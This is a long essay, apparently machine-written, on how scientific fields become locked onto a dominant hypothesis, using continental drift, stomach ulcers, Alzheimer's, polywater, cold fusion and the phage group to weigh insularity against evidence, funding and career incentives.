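# Scientific fields locked onto a dominant hypothesis, and whether insularity is the cause

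## What it means for a field to be locked onto a hypothesis

Scientists in a field usually share a view of what causes the thing they study, and they organise most of their work around it. Sometimes they keep to that view for decades while a better explanation, or at least a serious rival, gets almost no study. People often blame this on insularity, meaning that the members of the field trained together, review each other's papers and let few outsiders in. Other possible causes are the evidence available at the time, where the funding went, and what young researchers had to work on to get a job. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so it matters how much insularity is to blame. The question also matters today in AI safety research, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, a young field whose members are still choosing which ideas to build on.

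Three episodes from the history of science and medicine come up again and again in this argument.

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Most geologists thought that continents stay where they are, and many explained the matching fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener could not name a force strong enough to move a continent, and most geologists, especially in North America, rejected his idea. Geologists returned to it in the 1960s, when studies of the seafloor and of magnetism in old rocks provided new evidence and a workable mechanism. Within a few years most had accepted it as part of the theory of plate tectonics.

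For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, often brought on by stress, and treated them by reducing the acid. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, proposed that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* was the usual cause. If so, antibiotics could cure the disease. Many specialists doubted this at first, but by the mid-1990s antibiotics had become the recommended treatment for infected patients. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

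Since the early 1990s, the leading explanation of Alzheimer's disease has been that a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain and sets off the damage that ends in dementia. Rival explanations start with another protein, tau, or with inflammation, infection or the brain's blood supply. Many drugs aimed at amyloid failed in trials. Then two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline and won full approval in the United States in 2023 and 2024. Researchers still disagree about whether those results vindicate the hypothesis or show how little of the disease it explains.

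### When agreement is a problem

A dominant hypothesis is the explanation on which most of a field's researchers, grants and trials depend at a given time. A hypothesis can be dominant without being true, and even without the people working on it firmly believing it. It can also be a single assumption shared by rival theories. Some geologists in Wegener's day held that the earth was cooling and shrinking, so that continents could collapse into oceans, while others held that continents and oceans were permanent. Both camps assumed that continents do not travel long distances sideways, and that assumption was the dominant hypothesis.

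A dominant hypothesis is not a problem in itself, since most scientific consensus is right. Vickers (2022) makes one of the strongest cases for trusting consensus in *What is future-proof science?*. He proposes that a scientific claim will last if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would call it a fact, and if those scientists form a large, international and diverse community. He says no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. His best evidence comes from claims that scientists agreed on before they could observe them directly. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers notes that chemists had agreed the benzene ring was hexagonal before any microscope could show it, and microscopes later confirmed it. Instruments have since measured the movement of the continents, too.

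The rule is open to doubt because "diverse" is a vague word. After a consensus collapsed, a defender of the rule could always say that the community behind it had not been diverse enough. But the old hostility to continental drift does not refute the rule, because Wegener always had supporters in Europe, South Africa and Australia, and opposition to him never came near 95 per cent of the worldwide community.

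The demand for diversity also matters to the argument. Duede and Evans (2024) explain in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that researchers who share data, methods and collaborators can easily confirm one another's results, but each confirmation is weaker evidence because the same hidden error can run through all of them. By this reasoning, near-unanimity among people who trained in the same few laboratories is weaker evidence than near-unanimity among strangers, although the two will feel much alike to the researchers themselves.

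A field's neglect of rival hypotheses is also weak evidence that it is locked on. There are always more hypotheses than anyone can test. The American philosopher Charles Peirce complained more than a century ago that they come in a flood, while testing each one takes time, energy and money. A field that pursued every rival would spread its researchers too thinly to test any idea well.

A field is locked onto its dominant hypothesis when it stays with that hypothesis even though a rival was worth pursuing on the evidence then available. Whether the rival later proved right doesn't settle whether it was worth pursuing at the time. A field can therefore lock onto a hypothesis that is true. This matters most for Alzheimer's disease, where people on each side tend to judge the field's conduct by the latest drug trial. A successful amyloid drug would tell us something about amyloid, but not whether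 other explanations got a fair share of the work.

### Acceptance and pursuit

The definition depends on what "worth pursuing" means. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means judging it worth the work of stating it more exactly, drawing out its consequences, applying it to new problems and testing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, stress that pursuing a theory doesn't commit a scientist to believing it. Weaker reasons can also justify pursuit, so a suggestive analogy can be a good reason to spend a year on a theory even though it is a bad reason to believe it.

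For example, many nineteenth-century chemists built their research on John Dalton's atomic theory without believing it. Dalton had proposed that each element consists of its own kind of atom, and that atoms join in fixed proportions to make compounds. Nobody could observe an atom, and chemists disagreed for decades about how much the different atoms weighed. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990) quotes the chemist Edward Frankland, who did not want to be considered a "blind believer" in atoms. He could not accept the theory as true, but he had used it "as a useful ladder" and meant to keep doing so. His position was consistent, because the theory was worth working on before there was enough evidence to believe it.

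Scientists can also decide against pursuing a theory on the same kind of grounds. Whitt reports that in the 1880s the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff assessed the theory that explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules. Based on its results so far, he compared it to an investment that barely paid the going interest rate of 4 per cent, and concluded that it was not worth the capital. The theory went on to do very well, which shows that his judgement was unlucky but does not by itself show that it was a bad one in the 1880s.

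His comparison with investment is close to how Duerr and Fischer think research should be judged. They weigh the expected yield of a line of research (how valuable its possible results are, and how likely the work is to produce them) against its cost. The choice is simple when two projects differ only in yield or only in cost. Usually they differ in both, and then competent people have to weigh such things as explanatory power, coherence and fit with the evidence, which Duerr and Fischer do not think can normally be reduced to a calculation. The weighing is sometimes easy, as it was for the Higgs boson search at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or ruled it out, so the case for looking did not depend on confidence that it existed.

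The difference between accepting a hypothesis and pursuing it is even greater for a whole field than for one scientist. Suppose that the evidence gives the dominant hypothesis a 90 per cent chance of being right and a rival 10 per cent, and that the field has a hundred laboratories. Every scientist in the field should think the dominant hypothesis is more likely, but that doesn't mean all hundred laboratories should work on it. The hundredth laboratory to do so will probably add very little, whereas the first to work on the rival might establish within a few years whether 10 per cent was too high or too low. These numbers are made up, but the problem is general. A field can divide its labour badly even when every scientist in it holds the right belief and makes a defensible choice of project.

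A field is locked onto a hypothesis when it fails to investigate rivals, even if it has good reason not to believe them. Geologists of the 1920s had decent grounds for not accepting continental drift, as most philosophers who have studied the episode agree. The more serious criticism is that some of them refused to consider it even as a working hypothesis. Similarly, doctors in 1983 had no duty to believe that bacteria cause ulcers, but they could test the idea with drugs they already had. People who defend a field against the charge of lock-in often reply that the rival lacked proof. Lack of proof can justify not believing the rival, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a few more people should have looked into it.

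Nobody seems to have a tidy way to decide how much work on a rival hypothesis is enough. A field is clearly locked on if no one works on a promising rival, but when a few small, poorly funded groups do, someone has to judge whether the rival deserved two groups or twenty, and well-informed people will differ.

### How early choices raise the cost of later ones

A field can become locked onto a hypothesis without anyone behaving badly. The usual name for this process is path dependence. Early choices make it harder to choose differently later, so where a field ends up depends partly on where it happened to start. The standard example outside science is the typewriter keyboard. Typists learned one layout and manufacturers built for those typists, so a new layout would then have had to be much better to justify switching.

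Scientific fields find it harder to change approach over time because of things they cannot do without. Duede and Evans note that researchers must agree on which problems matter, which methods are acceptable and what counts as a good result, since otherwise they could not judge or trust each other's work. Students then spend years learning those methods, and by the time they run their own laboratories, switching to another approach would mean giving up much of their expertise. Instruments, software and databases are designed around the same choices, so questions framed in the old terms can be answered quickly, while new ones require building the tools first. Reviewers had the same training and can recognise good work of the familiar kind, but they expect unfamiliar work to provide the same kind of evidence.

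Grant committees add to the problem because they like to see preliminary results. A neglected rival hypothesis has few, because no one has paid for the work that would produce them, and its thin record then looks like a reason to keep neglecting it. Hardly anyone worked on continental drift in the 1940s, for example, partly because the war had taken geologists away to other tasks, so the theory made little progress. A geologist who counted the lack of progress against the theory would have been treating neglect as evidence that it was wrong.

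But not every early lead that lasts is a case of lock-in, and it can be hard to tell which ones are. Duede and Evans give an example from the history of artificial intelligence. For decades most researchers in that field built programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Early successes in chess and in proving theorems drew interest and funding away from neural networks, which learn from examples. Neural networks took over after the rule-based methods ran out of the tidy problems that suited them. This history looks like path dependence, but Duede and Evans also note that the computers of the time had too little power and storage, and researchers too little data, to make neural networks work well. Someone choosing between the two approaches in 1970 therefore had a good reason to prefer symbols. The sequence of events alone doesn't show how much of the long delay came from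 crowding out and how much from waiting for better computers and more data.

### Mabrok's account of science as a search that stops too early

In an April preprint, *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) turns path dependence into a general theory of science. He draws an analogy with gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network. A walker in fog wants to reach the lowest point in a landscape but can feel only the slope underfoot. By always stepping downhill, the walker will reach the bottom of some valley, called a local optimum, and will stop there even if a much deeper valley lies over the next ridge.

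Mabrok's landscape consists of all the frameworks that scientists could use to describe nature. Each framework $f$ has a cost $C(f)$, which goes up with what the framework fails to predict, with how hard it is to calculate anything from it, and with how far it obscures the structure of the thing it describes. Science moves by small improvements:

$$f_{t+1} = f_t - \eta \nabla C(f_t)$$

Here $\nabla C$ is the slope of the cost at the current framework, and $\eta$ is how fast the scientific community can absorb changes. He argues that science is now at a point where the slope is roughly zero, so small changes no longer help much, though some quite different framework has a lower cost. He says habits of human thought, mathematical tools and scientific institutions keep it there, as do war and politics, by steering money and people.

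Some of his examples are persuasive. In a clear case of path dependence, researchers keep using conventional tests of statistical significance, despite well-known faults and available alternatives, because journals, textbooks and reviewers expect them and no single researcher gains by changing alone. He also describes how Haithem Taha and a colleague derived a new theory of how wings produce lift, published in 2022, from a principle of mechanics that the pioneers of aviation could have used but did not. Mabrok says it covers wing shapes for which the standard theory fails.

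As a theory of science in general, though, this is one author's proposal, and he leaves most of it untested. He never measures the cost $C$ for any framework, gives no rule for combining its three ingredients, and does not say what would make two frameworks close or distant. Without these, the equation is only a metaphor. In several of his case studies, the better framework is itself a conjecture. Turbulence, for example, may be hard because physicists describe fluids with the wrong sort of mathematics, but it may be hard whatever mathematics they use. He answers the objection that science does have revolutions by saying they are too rare and too modest for the size of the landscape. Nobody knows that size, so it is difficult to see what observation could count against him.

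Mabrok also uses a different standard. He compares a field with the best framework anyone could possibly have, whereas lock-in depends on what people at the time had reason to try. A field could be in one of his shallow valleys without being locked in, because no rival was available. He also deals mostly with mathematical languages and broad ways of describing things, which can often be swapped without changing any predictions. Continental drift, ulcers and Alzheimer's disease, none of which he discusses, involve claims about causes, and a doctor can test such a claim by giving a patient antibiotics and seeing whether the ulcer comes back.

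Mabrok holds that the mechanisms reinforce one another, and he is probably right. But then any field that has been stuck for long will show insularity, one-sided funding and cautious career choices together, so finding insularity there will not show that it was the cause. For the question of insularity, this is the most important gap in his account.

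## Insularity and its rivals as explanations of scientific error

Determining whether insularity caused a field to get stuck requires a precise definition of insularity and an account of what would look different if the cause were something else.

Insularity covers two properties. Cohesion is how densely a field's members are connected to each other and how far they share training and assumptions. Closure is how hard it is for outsiders and outside ideas to enter the field.

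Cohesion is the easier one to measure. As Harvey (2012) notes in *Social Research Glossary*, people who study social networks look at their density, among other things. If a field has $n$ members and $L$ pairs of them have worked together, then

$$\text{density} = \frac{L}{n(n-1)/2}$$

which is the number of working pairs divided by the number of possible pairs. Twenty researchers make 190 possible pairs, so if 95 pairs have worked together the density is 0.5. This leaves out shared training, since two people who have never met may have learned the same assumptions from the same teacher.

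To measure how closed a field is, one would compare how insiders and outsiders fare with work of the same quality. If a journal accepts 40 per cent of good papers from insiders and only 10 per cent of equally good papers from outsiders, the field is fairly closed. But somebody has to decide which papers are equally good, and the obvious people to ask are the field's own reviewers, whose judgement is in doubt.

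A field can be cohesive without being insular. In the 1940s the phage group, a small circle of biologists and physicists who studied the viruses that infect bacteria, worked together closely but ran a summer course to bring in newcomers. In a hypothetical medical speciality with the opposite pattern, the members are scattered over a hundred hospitals and hardly ever collaborate, but they all read one journal, whose editor prints only work by people who hold the speciality's own diploma. An outsider's cure could go unnoticed there for years even though the members barely know one another. Encouraging rival groups would help a field that is too cohesive, but it would do little for this speciality, which needs an editor willing to print outsiders' work.

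### What each cause would leave behind

Three causes other than insularity could explain a field's error. The evidence may have been misleading, or too weak to distinguish the dominant hypothesis from its rival. One or a few funders may have paid for most of the work and backed one hypothesis. Or career incentives may have kept researchers away from the rival, because jobs and promotions went to those who published steadily on familiar topics. Studying the rival could then harm a researcher's career, even if they thought it promising and had a grant to study it.

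Unlike the other causes, the available evidence can justify a field's neglect of a rival hypothesis. If the evidence gave nobody a good reason to work on the rival, the field was wrong but not locked on. If it justified some work, one of the other causes must explain why nobody did any.

The causes should leave different traces. The table treats cohesion and closure separately.

| Cause | When the field drops the rival | Whether separate communities differ | What outsiders with their own money do | What ends the episode |
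|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | After tests go against it, or when nobody can test it | They agree if they have the same data | Stay away, or try it and find nothing clear | New data or instruments, which persuade insiders too |
| Concentrated money | When a funder turns away from it | They differ if their funders do | Take it up and make progress | A new funder or budget |
| Career incentives | When it stops producing quick papers, with the young leaving first | They differ if their rules for hiring and promotion do | Take it up if they don't need a job in the field | An early success that makes the topic safe |
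| Cohesion | Early and quickly, before much testing | They differ according to who talks to whom, even with the same data | Take it up, because the field's opinion doesn't reach them | A sudden swing once enough members have switched |
| Closure | As soon as it arrives, because of who proposed it | They differ according to who controls journals, grants and jobs | Take it up, get results and fail to get a hearing | Gatekeepers retire or die, or outsiders produce a result anyone can check |

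None of these signs is conclusive alone. When privately funded outsiders take up a rival hypothesis and make progress, the state of the evidence is less likely to explain the field's error, but their progress doesn't help much in choosing among the other causes. Differences between communities are more informative if the communities had the same data, which is often hard to establish.

How fast a field abandons a dominant hypothesis is especially easy to misread, because a fast switch is compatible with both insularity and a proper response to evidence. A community responding properly to evidence might change its mind within a few years of a new discovery. In the computer model of *The Underlying Social Dynamics of Paradigm Shifts*, scientists who pay attention to their peers' experience also switch suddenly, after a long period in which almost nobody does. To tell the two explanations apart,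 it would help to know what people were doing just before the switch, and whether those with few ties to the field had already changed their minds.

### The argument from precedent

People who worry about an insular field today often argue from the famous cases. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The field was wrong.
2. The rival was worth pursuing on the evidence then available.
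3. The field did not pursue it.
4. Insularity was the reason.
5. The present field is insular in the same way.

The conclusion is that the present field is probably neglecting something it ought to study.

The premise that the field was wrong is less certain than it sounds. Drugs that reduced stomach acid did heal ulcers, though the ulcers often came back, so the doctors who prescribed them were partly right. Nobody can yet say how wrong the Alzheimer's field was, or whether it was wrong at all. A defender of the argument could drop this premise, because a field can lock onto a true hypothesis. But the old cases would then be much less persuasive, since they alarm people mainly because the experts turned out to be mistaken.

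Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether the rival hypothesis was worth pursuing. Anyone who knows that continents move will find the matching fossils more striking than geologists did in 1925, when they had other explanations for the fossils and many other puzzles to work on. A fair judgement has to consider the critics' reasons for rejecting the hypothesis as carefully as the arguments for it.

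How neglected an idea seems also depends partly on who tells the story. Scientists whose idea wins after a long struggle tend to remember the people who ignored them better than the few who helped. A historian who looked only at Wegener's American critics would miss his supporters elsewhere. Usually some work on the idea continued, and the dispute is over whether it was enough.

The claim that insularity was the cause usually gets the least support, though it needs the most. Supporting it requires showing that a less insular community with the same evidence, funding and career rules treated the rival hypothesis better. It isn't enough to show that the specialists all knew each other, because specialists nearly always do.

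What it means for the present field to be "insular in the same way" as the old one depends on whether closure to outsiders or internal cohesion did the harm in the past. If closure did, a young field that is tightly knit but welcomes outsiders doesn't resemble the old one in the way that matters. If cohesion did, welcoming outsiders may not protect the young field, because newcomers can absorb its shared assumptions.

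Even if all five premises are true, they don't show that lock-in is probable, because a handful of cases can't establish how often insular fields go wrong. Suppose that 800 of a thousand scientific fields are insular, and that insularity makes no difference, so that 5 per cent of fields of either kind lock onto a hypothesis. Then 40 insular fields and 10 others are locked on. A historian who studied only those 50 would find insularity in 80 per cent of them and might well take it for the cause. But 80 per cent of the other 950 fields are insular too, and the historian has to study some of those as well to learn anything about the cause.

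### Cases chosen because the outsider won

The famous cases also mislead because nobody would retell them if the outsider had been wrong. A stubborn scientist whose idea contradicts the textbooks and is rejected by experts who have never tested it sounds like Wegener or Marshall. Most people who fit that description were wrong, and two of the best-known failures show how closely they can resemble the successes.

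In the 1960s N. N. Fedyakin, at a technical institute in Kostroma in the Soviet Union, reported that water condensing in very thin glass tubes turned into a different substance. He began working with the better-known chemist Boris Derjaguin, and they found that the substance froze at about −50°C and boiled near 300°C. After Derjaguin described it at international meetings, American chemists studied it and found that it absorbed infrared light quite differently from water. They suggested that its molecules had linked into a network, so it became known as "polywater".

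The chemist Denis Rousseau helped disprove polywater. Rousseau (1992) describes in *Case Studies in Pathological Science* how he and a colleague aimed a laser at a sample and saw it turn to black char, which water could not do. At Bell Laboratories he found that his samples were full of sodium and other impurities. Believers accepted this but said their own samples were clean. He then made polywater from heavy water, whose heavier hydrogen should have changed the infrared pattern, but the pattern stayed the same. Finally, he wrung out his T-shirt after a game of handball and tested the sweat, which gave nearly the same pattern as polywater. After he published that result, almost all polywater research stopped.

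Chemists were open to polywater. The idea came from a little-known Soviet laboratory at the height of the Cold War, yet it reached leading American laboratories within a few years, and Bell Laboratories gave the analysis of Rousseau's samples top priority. This attention was reasonable given the early evidence. Chemists could also drop the idea quickly because they had tests of high evidential power, meaning tests very likely to expose a false hypothesis.

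Cold fusion comes even closer to the heroic story. In March 1989 two electrochemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature by running a current through heavy water between platinum and palladium electrodes. They were outsiders to nuclear physics and said they had spent $100,000 of their own money. They also said their best run produced four and a half times as much energy as they put in. But that much fusion should have released enough neutrons to kill everyone in the room, and they had detected about a billionth of that number. They attributed the difference to an unknown nuclear process.

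Other laboratories could not reproduce the heat reliably and found no neutrons above the normal background. A team led by Michael Salamon, a physicist at Pons's university, took measurements in Pons's laboratory for more than five weeks and found no sign of fusion. Some laboratories had found tritium, a possible product of fusion, but by June 1990 researchers had traced it to contamination in the palladium. A few enthusiasts still work on cold fusion, but mainstream physicists reject it.

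Pons and Fleischmann were outsiders with their own money who said they had results and met a hostile field, so by the signs in the table they look like victims of closure. A historian can tell them from Marshall and Warren only by considering that they lacked a result other people could reproduce.

Rousseau thinks that failures of this kind have recognisable symptoms. The effect is close to the limit of detection, and the discoverers disregard established theory and never do the experiment that could prove them wrong. Bauer disagrees in *'Pathological Science' is not Scientific Misconduct*, arguing that how people worked on polywater and cold fusion is hard to distinguish from how they work in scientific revolutions. He has a point about the disregard for theory, since critics of continental drift could have made the same complaint about Wegener. Avoiding the decisive experiment seems a better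 warning sign, although it is easier to recognise afterwards than during the research.

A field's resistance to outsiders can also protect it from error. *Toward a general theory of pathological science* accepts that a dominant way of thinking can trap researchers when a field is ready for a revolution, but argues that it more often keeps them from mistakes. On this view, Pons and Fleischmann erred because they left the field they knew without mastering the one they entered. If a field is open to outsiders, competent people will have to spend time on claims like theirs. The time lost is sometimes modest. Chemists spent a few years on polywater, much less time than people with ulcers waited for antibiotics.

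These failures aren't a fair sample either, because people remember them for being spectacular. Most rejected ideas were forgotten, and some of them may have been right. If nobody revives a good idea after a field drops it, no one will write its history. Looking only at the famous successes therefore makes outsiders seem right more often than they are, but it also hides the worst cases of lock-in, the ones that never ended. Nobody knows how large either error is.

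### Close groups that made discoveries

Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins proposed in *Science* in 1972 that most scientific change starts in "coherent groups", small circles of researchers who work together intensely and care a great deal about the work (recounted in Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017, *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work*). In their account, a larger, looser network of scientists then grows up around each group. If cohesion by itself locked fields onto their hypotheses, such tightly knit groups ought to be bad at finding new ones.

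Mullins had worked out much of this from the phage group, which he described the same year in *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972). The group, named after the viruses it studied, began at the end of 1940, when Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had turned to biology, met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working in New York. Luria later thought that nobody else at the time was studying phage for what it could reveal about molecular biology, according to a memoir of Delbrück in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). The two began working together in the summer of 1941 at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island.

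Most researchers in their field used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so hardly anyone could compare results. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven viruses that all infect the same strain of bacteria. This agreement, which the National Academy of Sciences memoir calls the "phage treaty", made the group more uniform, and that let laboratories check and build on each other's findings.

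The group was also unusually open. In 1945 Delbrück began teaching a summer course on phage, which became the usual way to join the group. Johnston's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* describes the people he gathered there as few but diverse. The group exchanged researchers with the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Its members helped found molecular biology, and Delbrück and Luria shared a Nobel Prize with their colleague Alfred Hershey in 1969.

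The treaty's shared materials made the group productive, but they also kept it from seeing something important. All seven viruses kill the bacteria they infect, whereas some other viruses can lie dormant in a bacterium for many generations. Delbrück doubted for years that this happened, and he could not have observed it in the viruses his group had chosen. André Lwoff, working with different bacteria in a separate laboratory at the Pasteur Institute, showed around 1950 that it did. The Americans soon heard about his result because the two laboratories were in regular contact.

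The phage group is a single case, and choosing it because it succeeded repeats the mistake of choosing Wegener. In Harvey's summary, Mullins held that most coherent groups have no effect on the course of science, and that those that do also need a programme of research, good leadership, institutional support and some luck. Harvey complains that Mullins generalised from a few unsystematic examples and never asked how the money reached some groups and not others. The phage group shows that a cohesive group need not be closed or stuck, but it can't show that cohesion helps on average.

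Cohesion may still lead to closure later. In Mullins's account, a new speciality starts with scattered people who see a problem the same way. They begin to talk and write papers together, then settle into clusters around a few leaders and their students. At that stage their outside contacts, especially the students', narrow to people with similar interests. Some privacy may help a young idea, which can look foolish before its supporters have worked it out. In his endorsement of Parker's book on the Resilience Alliance, a close group of ecologists, the sociologist Gary Alan Fine calls private places for developing hypotheses and friendships crucial to secure knowledge. Privacy becomes a problem if the group keeps to itself after its idea has become dominant.

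A group's size relative to its field also matters. The phage group was a small part of biology, and thousands of biologists outside it still held other views and could have corrected it. When a coherent group makes up nearly all of a field, few outsiders are left to correct its errors.

### When the causes work through each other

The causes treated so far as competitors often can't be assigned separate shares of the blame, because one works through another.

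Career incentives show this most clearly. Apart from a living, scientists largely want recognition from their careers, and it comes from their peers. Hackett and colleagues trace this idea to the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who argued in 1965 that scientists keep each other in line by giving or withholding recognition in everyday contact in corridors and laboratories. A young scientist who avoids a rival hypothesis for the sake of her career is therefore responding to her colleagues' opinion of that hypothesis. Duede and Evans add that conservative choices of topic benefit scientists at first, and that in time people have to work on a field's core ideas to show that they belong to it.

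A made-up example shows how closed reviewing and job insecurity can combine to keep a researcher away from a rival hypothesis. Suppose a young researcher has a 30 per cent chance of getting a solid result within three years if she works on the dominant hypothesis, and a 25 per cent chance if she works on the rival. In an open field, reviewers give proper credit to 80 per cent of solid results of either kind. Her chance of getting a credited result is then 24 per cent on the dominant hypothesis and 20 per cent on the rival, and she may well choose the rival if she finds it more interesting. In a closed field, reviewers credit only 20 per cent of solid results that favour the rival, so her chance there falls to 5 per cent and she would be unwise to try. But if she has a permanent job and enough money to carry on, the 5 per cent need not stop her. Since it takes both the closed reviewers and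 the insecure job to keep her away, neither explains her choice on its own.

Funding is likewise hard to separate from insularity. Established scientists sit on the panels that award grants, so a closed field can deny money to a rival hypothesis even if no funder has decided against it. Funders can also make a field more cohesive without meaning to. Duede and Evans warn that agencies that require researchers to share their data and software may later be unwilling to pay for alternatives that look redundant, so more and more researchers use the same data and software.

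These causes can still be studied, but it is more useful to ask what would have happened if one of them had been different than to ask which one was responsible. Would the rival hypothesis have got a proper trial if the same reviewers had been judging people with secure jobs, or if the same young researchers without secure jobs could have sent their work to other reviewers? Historical cases sometimes come close to such an experiment, when two communities have much the same evidence but train, pay and judge their members differently.

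## Continental drift and the standards of American geology

The early debate over continental drift comes close to such an experiment. Geologists in the United States, Europe and the southern hemisphere could all read Wegener's book and the replies to it, yet by the 1930s they had formed very different opinions of drift.

### Sideways movement in place of sinking land

Wegener got the idea of continental drift around Christmas 1910 from a map of the Atlantic, according to the Geological Society of London's *100 years of mobilism*. The coasts on either side seemed to fit together, and the fit was even better along the underwater edges where the shallow seabed drops to the deep ocean. He presented the idea in a lecture in January 1912, published it that year, and expanded it into a 1915 book that he kept revising until 1929. Others had noticed the fit earlier. The geographer Abraham Ortelius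 wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and floods had torn America away from Europe and Africa, as Pellegrini (2019) recounts in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*. But Wegener was the first to defend the idea fully, with evidence from several sciences.

Besides the fit of the coasts and the matching fossils of land plants and animals, he pointed to rock formations and mountain belts that ended at one shore of the Atlantic and seemed to resume on the other. Some regions that are now temperate contained fossils and deposits typical of cold climates, and others contained ones typical of hot climates, as if the land had moved through the climate zones. He also cited Danish longitude measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west, but the apparent movement was almost certainly a measurement error. Continents move only a few centimetres a year, so Greenland would have shifted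 by less than a metre in twenty years, far too little for the surveyors of the time to detect.

Most geologists then explained mountains by supposing that the earth was cooling and therefore shrinking. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared the earth to a drying apple whose skin wrinkles. He thought that large pieces of the crust had collapsed to become ocean floor, while old ocean floor could become dry land. He explained the presence of the same fossils in India, Africa and South America by supposing that all three had belonged to one huge continent, parts of which had since sunk. The American geologist James Dwight Dana thought instead that continents and ocean basins had formed early, from minerals that solidify at different temperatures, and had stayed where they were. In his view, mountains rose where continents met oceans because the earth's shrinking produced the most pressure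 there.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes three discoveries that had discredited the theory of a shrinking earth by the early twentieth century. Geologists mapping the Alps and the Appalachians found rock layers so tightly folded that the crust there must have shortened by hundreds of miles, more than any plausible shrinking could explain. Physicists found that radioactive elements in rocks give off heat, so scientists no longer had reason to assume that the earth was steadily cooling. And surveyors found that mountains float on denser material below, a balance called isostasy. Continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so they could not have sunk to become ocean floor, as Suess supposed they had.

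This left geologists with a contradiction. The fossils indicated that the continents had once been connected, but isostasy ruled out the sunken land supposed to have connected them. Wegener resolved the contradiction by proposing that the continents themselves had moved apart.

### Whether drift lacked a mechanism

The usual explanation for the failure of continental drift is that Wegener had no plausible mechanism. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011), a paper on why some scientific ideas succeed, repeats this explanation.

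This is partly true. Wegener suggested that the earth's rotation pushed continents away from the poles, and that the pull of the sun and moon dragged them sideways. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and others calculated that these forces were far too weak. In a respected 1924 book, Jeffreys also argued from the behaviour of earthquake waves that the earth's interior was too stiff for continents to move through it. Wegener accepted that the problem was unsolved, writing in 1929 that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared" (quoted in NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*).

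Oreskes nevertheless calls the usual explanation false, because other scientists proposed better mechanisms and American opposition did not soften. These scientists started from the fact that Scandinavia is still rising, thousands of years after the ice sheet that weighed it down melted, so the material underneath must flow, given enough time. The Irish geologist John Joly suggested that heat from radioactive elements builds up until the layer beneath the continents begins to melt, and then even small forces can move the continents. Reginald Daly of Harvard, the leading American defender of drift, thought that sediment piling up at the edge of a continent could unbalance it until part of it broke off and slid downhill over a glassy layer.

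The British geologist Arthur Holmes came closest to the modern answer. In 1929 he proposed that radioactive heat makes rock in the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, rise and sink in slow currents. A current that rose and spread beneath a continent would split it and carry the pieces apart. His reply to Jeffreys was that the same rock can be rigid when an earthquake wave passes through it in seconds and still flow under steady pressure over millions of years.

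Wegener also defended drift by arguing that the forces that move continents must be the same ones that fold mountains. Once the theory of a shrinking earth had failed, geologists had no agreed explanation for mountains either, but they did not doubt that mountains existed. This defence is good but incomplete, because a missing cause counts for more when the effect itself is in doubt, and drift, unlike mountains, was inferred from indirect evidence.

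Weber and Šešelja's *In Defence of Rationalist Accounts of the Continental Drift Debate* (2020) gives a more careful version of the usual explanation. It argues that established physics gave scientists a positive reason to oppose Wegener's theory, and that Holmes's model was too tentative and had too little evidence behind it to justify accepting drift. The dates partly support this argument, because much of the American debate took place before Holmes published. Since no one could observe currents in the mantle either, it would be more accurate to say that drift lacked a mechanism anyone could test. This explains well why few geologists were sure of drift. It does less to explain why American geologists were so hostile to it, since geologists in other countries had no better mechanism and some of them adopted the theory.

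### Isostasy and American standards

Oreskes (1999) argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* that the theory conflicted with American geologists' standards for good scientific work. The clearest example is how they understood isostasy.

The idea of isostasy came from a surveying puzzle in nineteenth-century India. Surveyors found that distances they measured along the ground did not match those they calculated from the stars. The likely cause was the gravity of the Himalayas, which pulls a plumb line slightly to one side. But the discrepancy was smaller than the mountains should have caused, so there had to be something unusually light beneath them. John Henry Pratt and George Biddell Airy each explained this differently.

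In Pratt's model, every column of rock extends down to the same depth, and the taller columns consist of lighter rock. If $D$ is that depth below sea level and $\rho_0$ is the density of a column whose top is at sea level, then a column that rises to a height $h$ must have the density

$$\rho_h = \rho_0 \frac{D}{D+h}$$

so that both columns weigh the same. In Airy's model, the crust has the same density everywhere but varies in thickness. A mountain floats like an iceberg, with a root extending down into the denser mantle. If the crust has density $\rho_c$ and the mantle $\rho_m$, the depth of the root is

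$$r = h \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m - \rho_c}$$

With typical densities of 2.8 and 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre, mountains 3 kilometres high would have a root about 17 kilometres deep. Under Pratt's model with a depth of 100 kilometres, the rock of the same mountains would be about 3 per cent lighter than rock under the plains, and the mountains would have no root.

In the early twentieth century two American geodesists (scientists who measure the earth's shape and gravity), John Hayford and William Bowie, applied Pratt's model to the whole United States. It was easier to calculate with than Airy's, because a single depth served for the entire country, and it gave very accurate predictions. Other scientists at first took this success as proof of isostasy, but many Americans later took it as proof of Pratt's version in particular. If continents moved, however, large forces would squeeze the crust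 and thicken it in some places, as in Airy's model. Drift therefore seemed to contradict some of the best measurements in American science.

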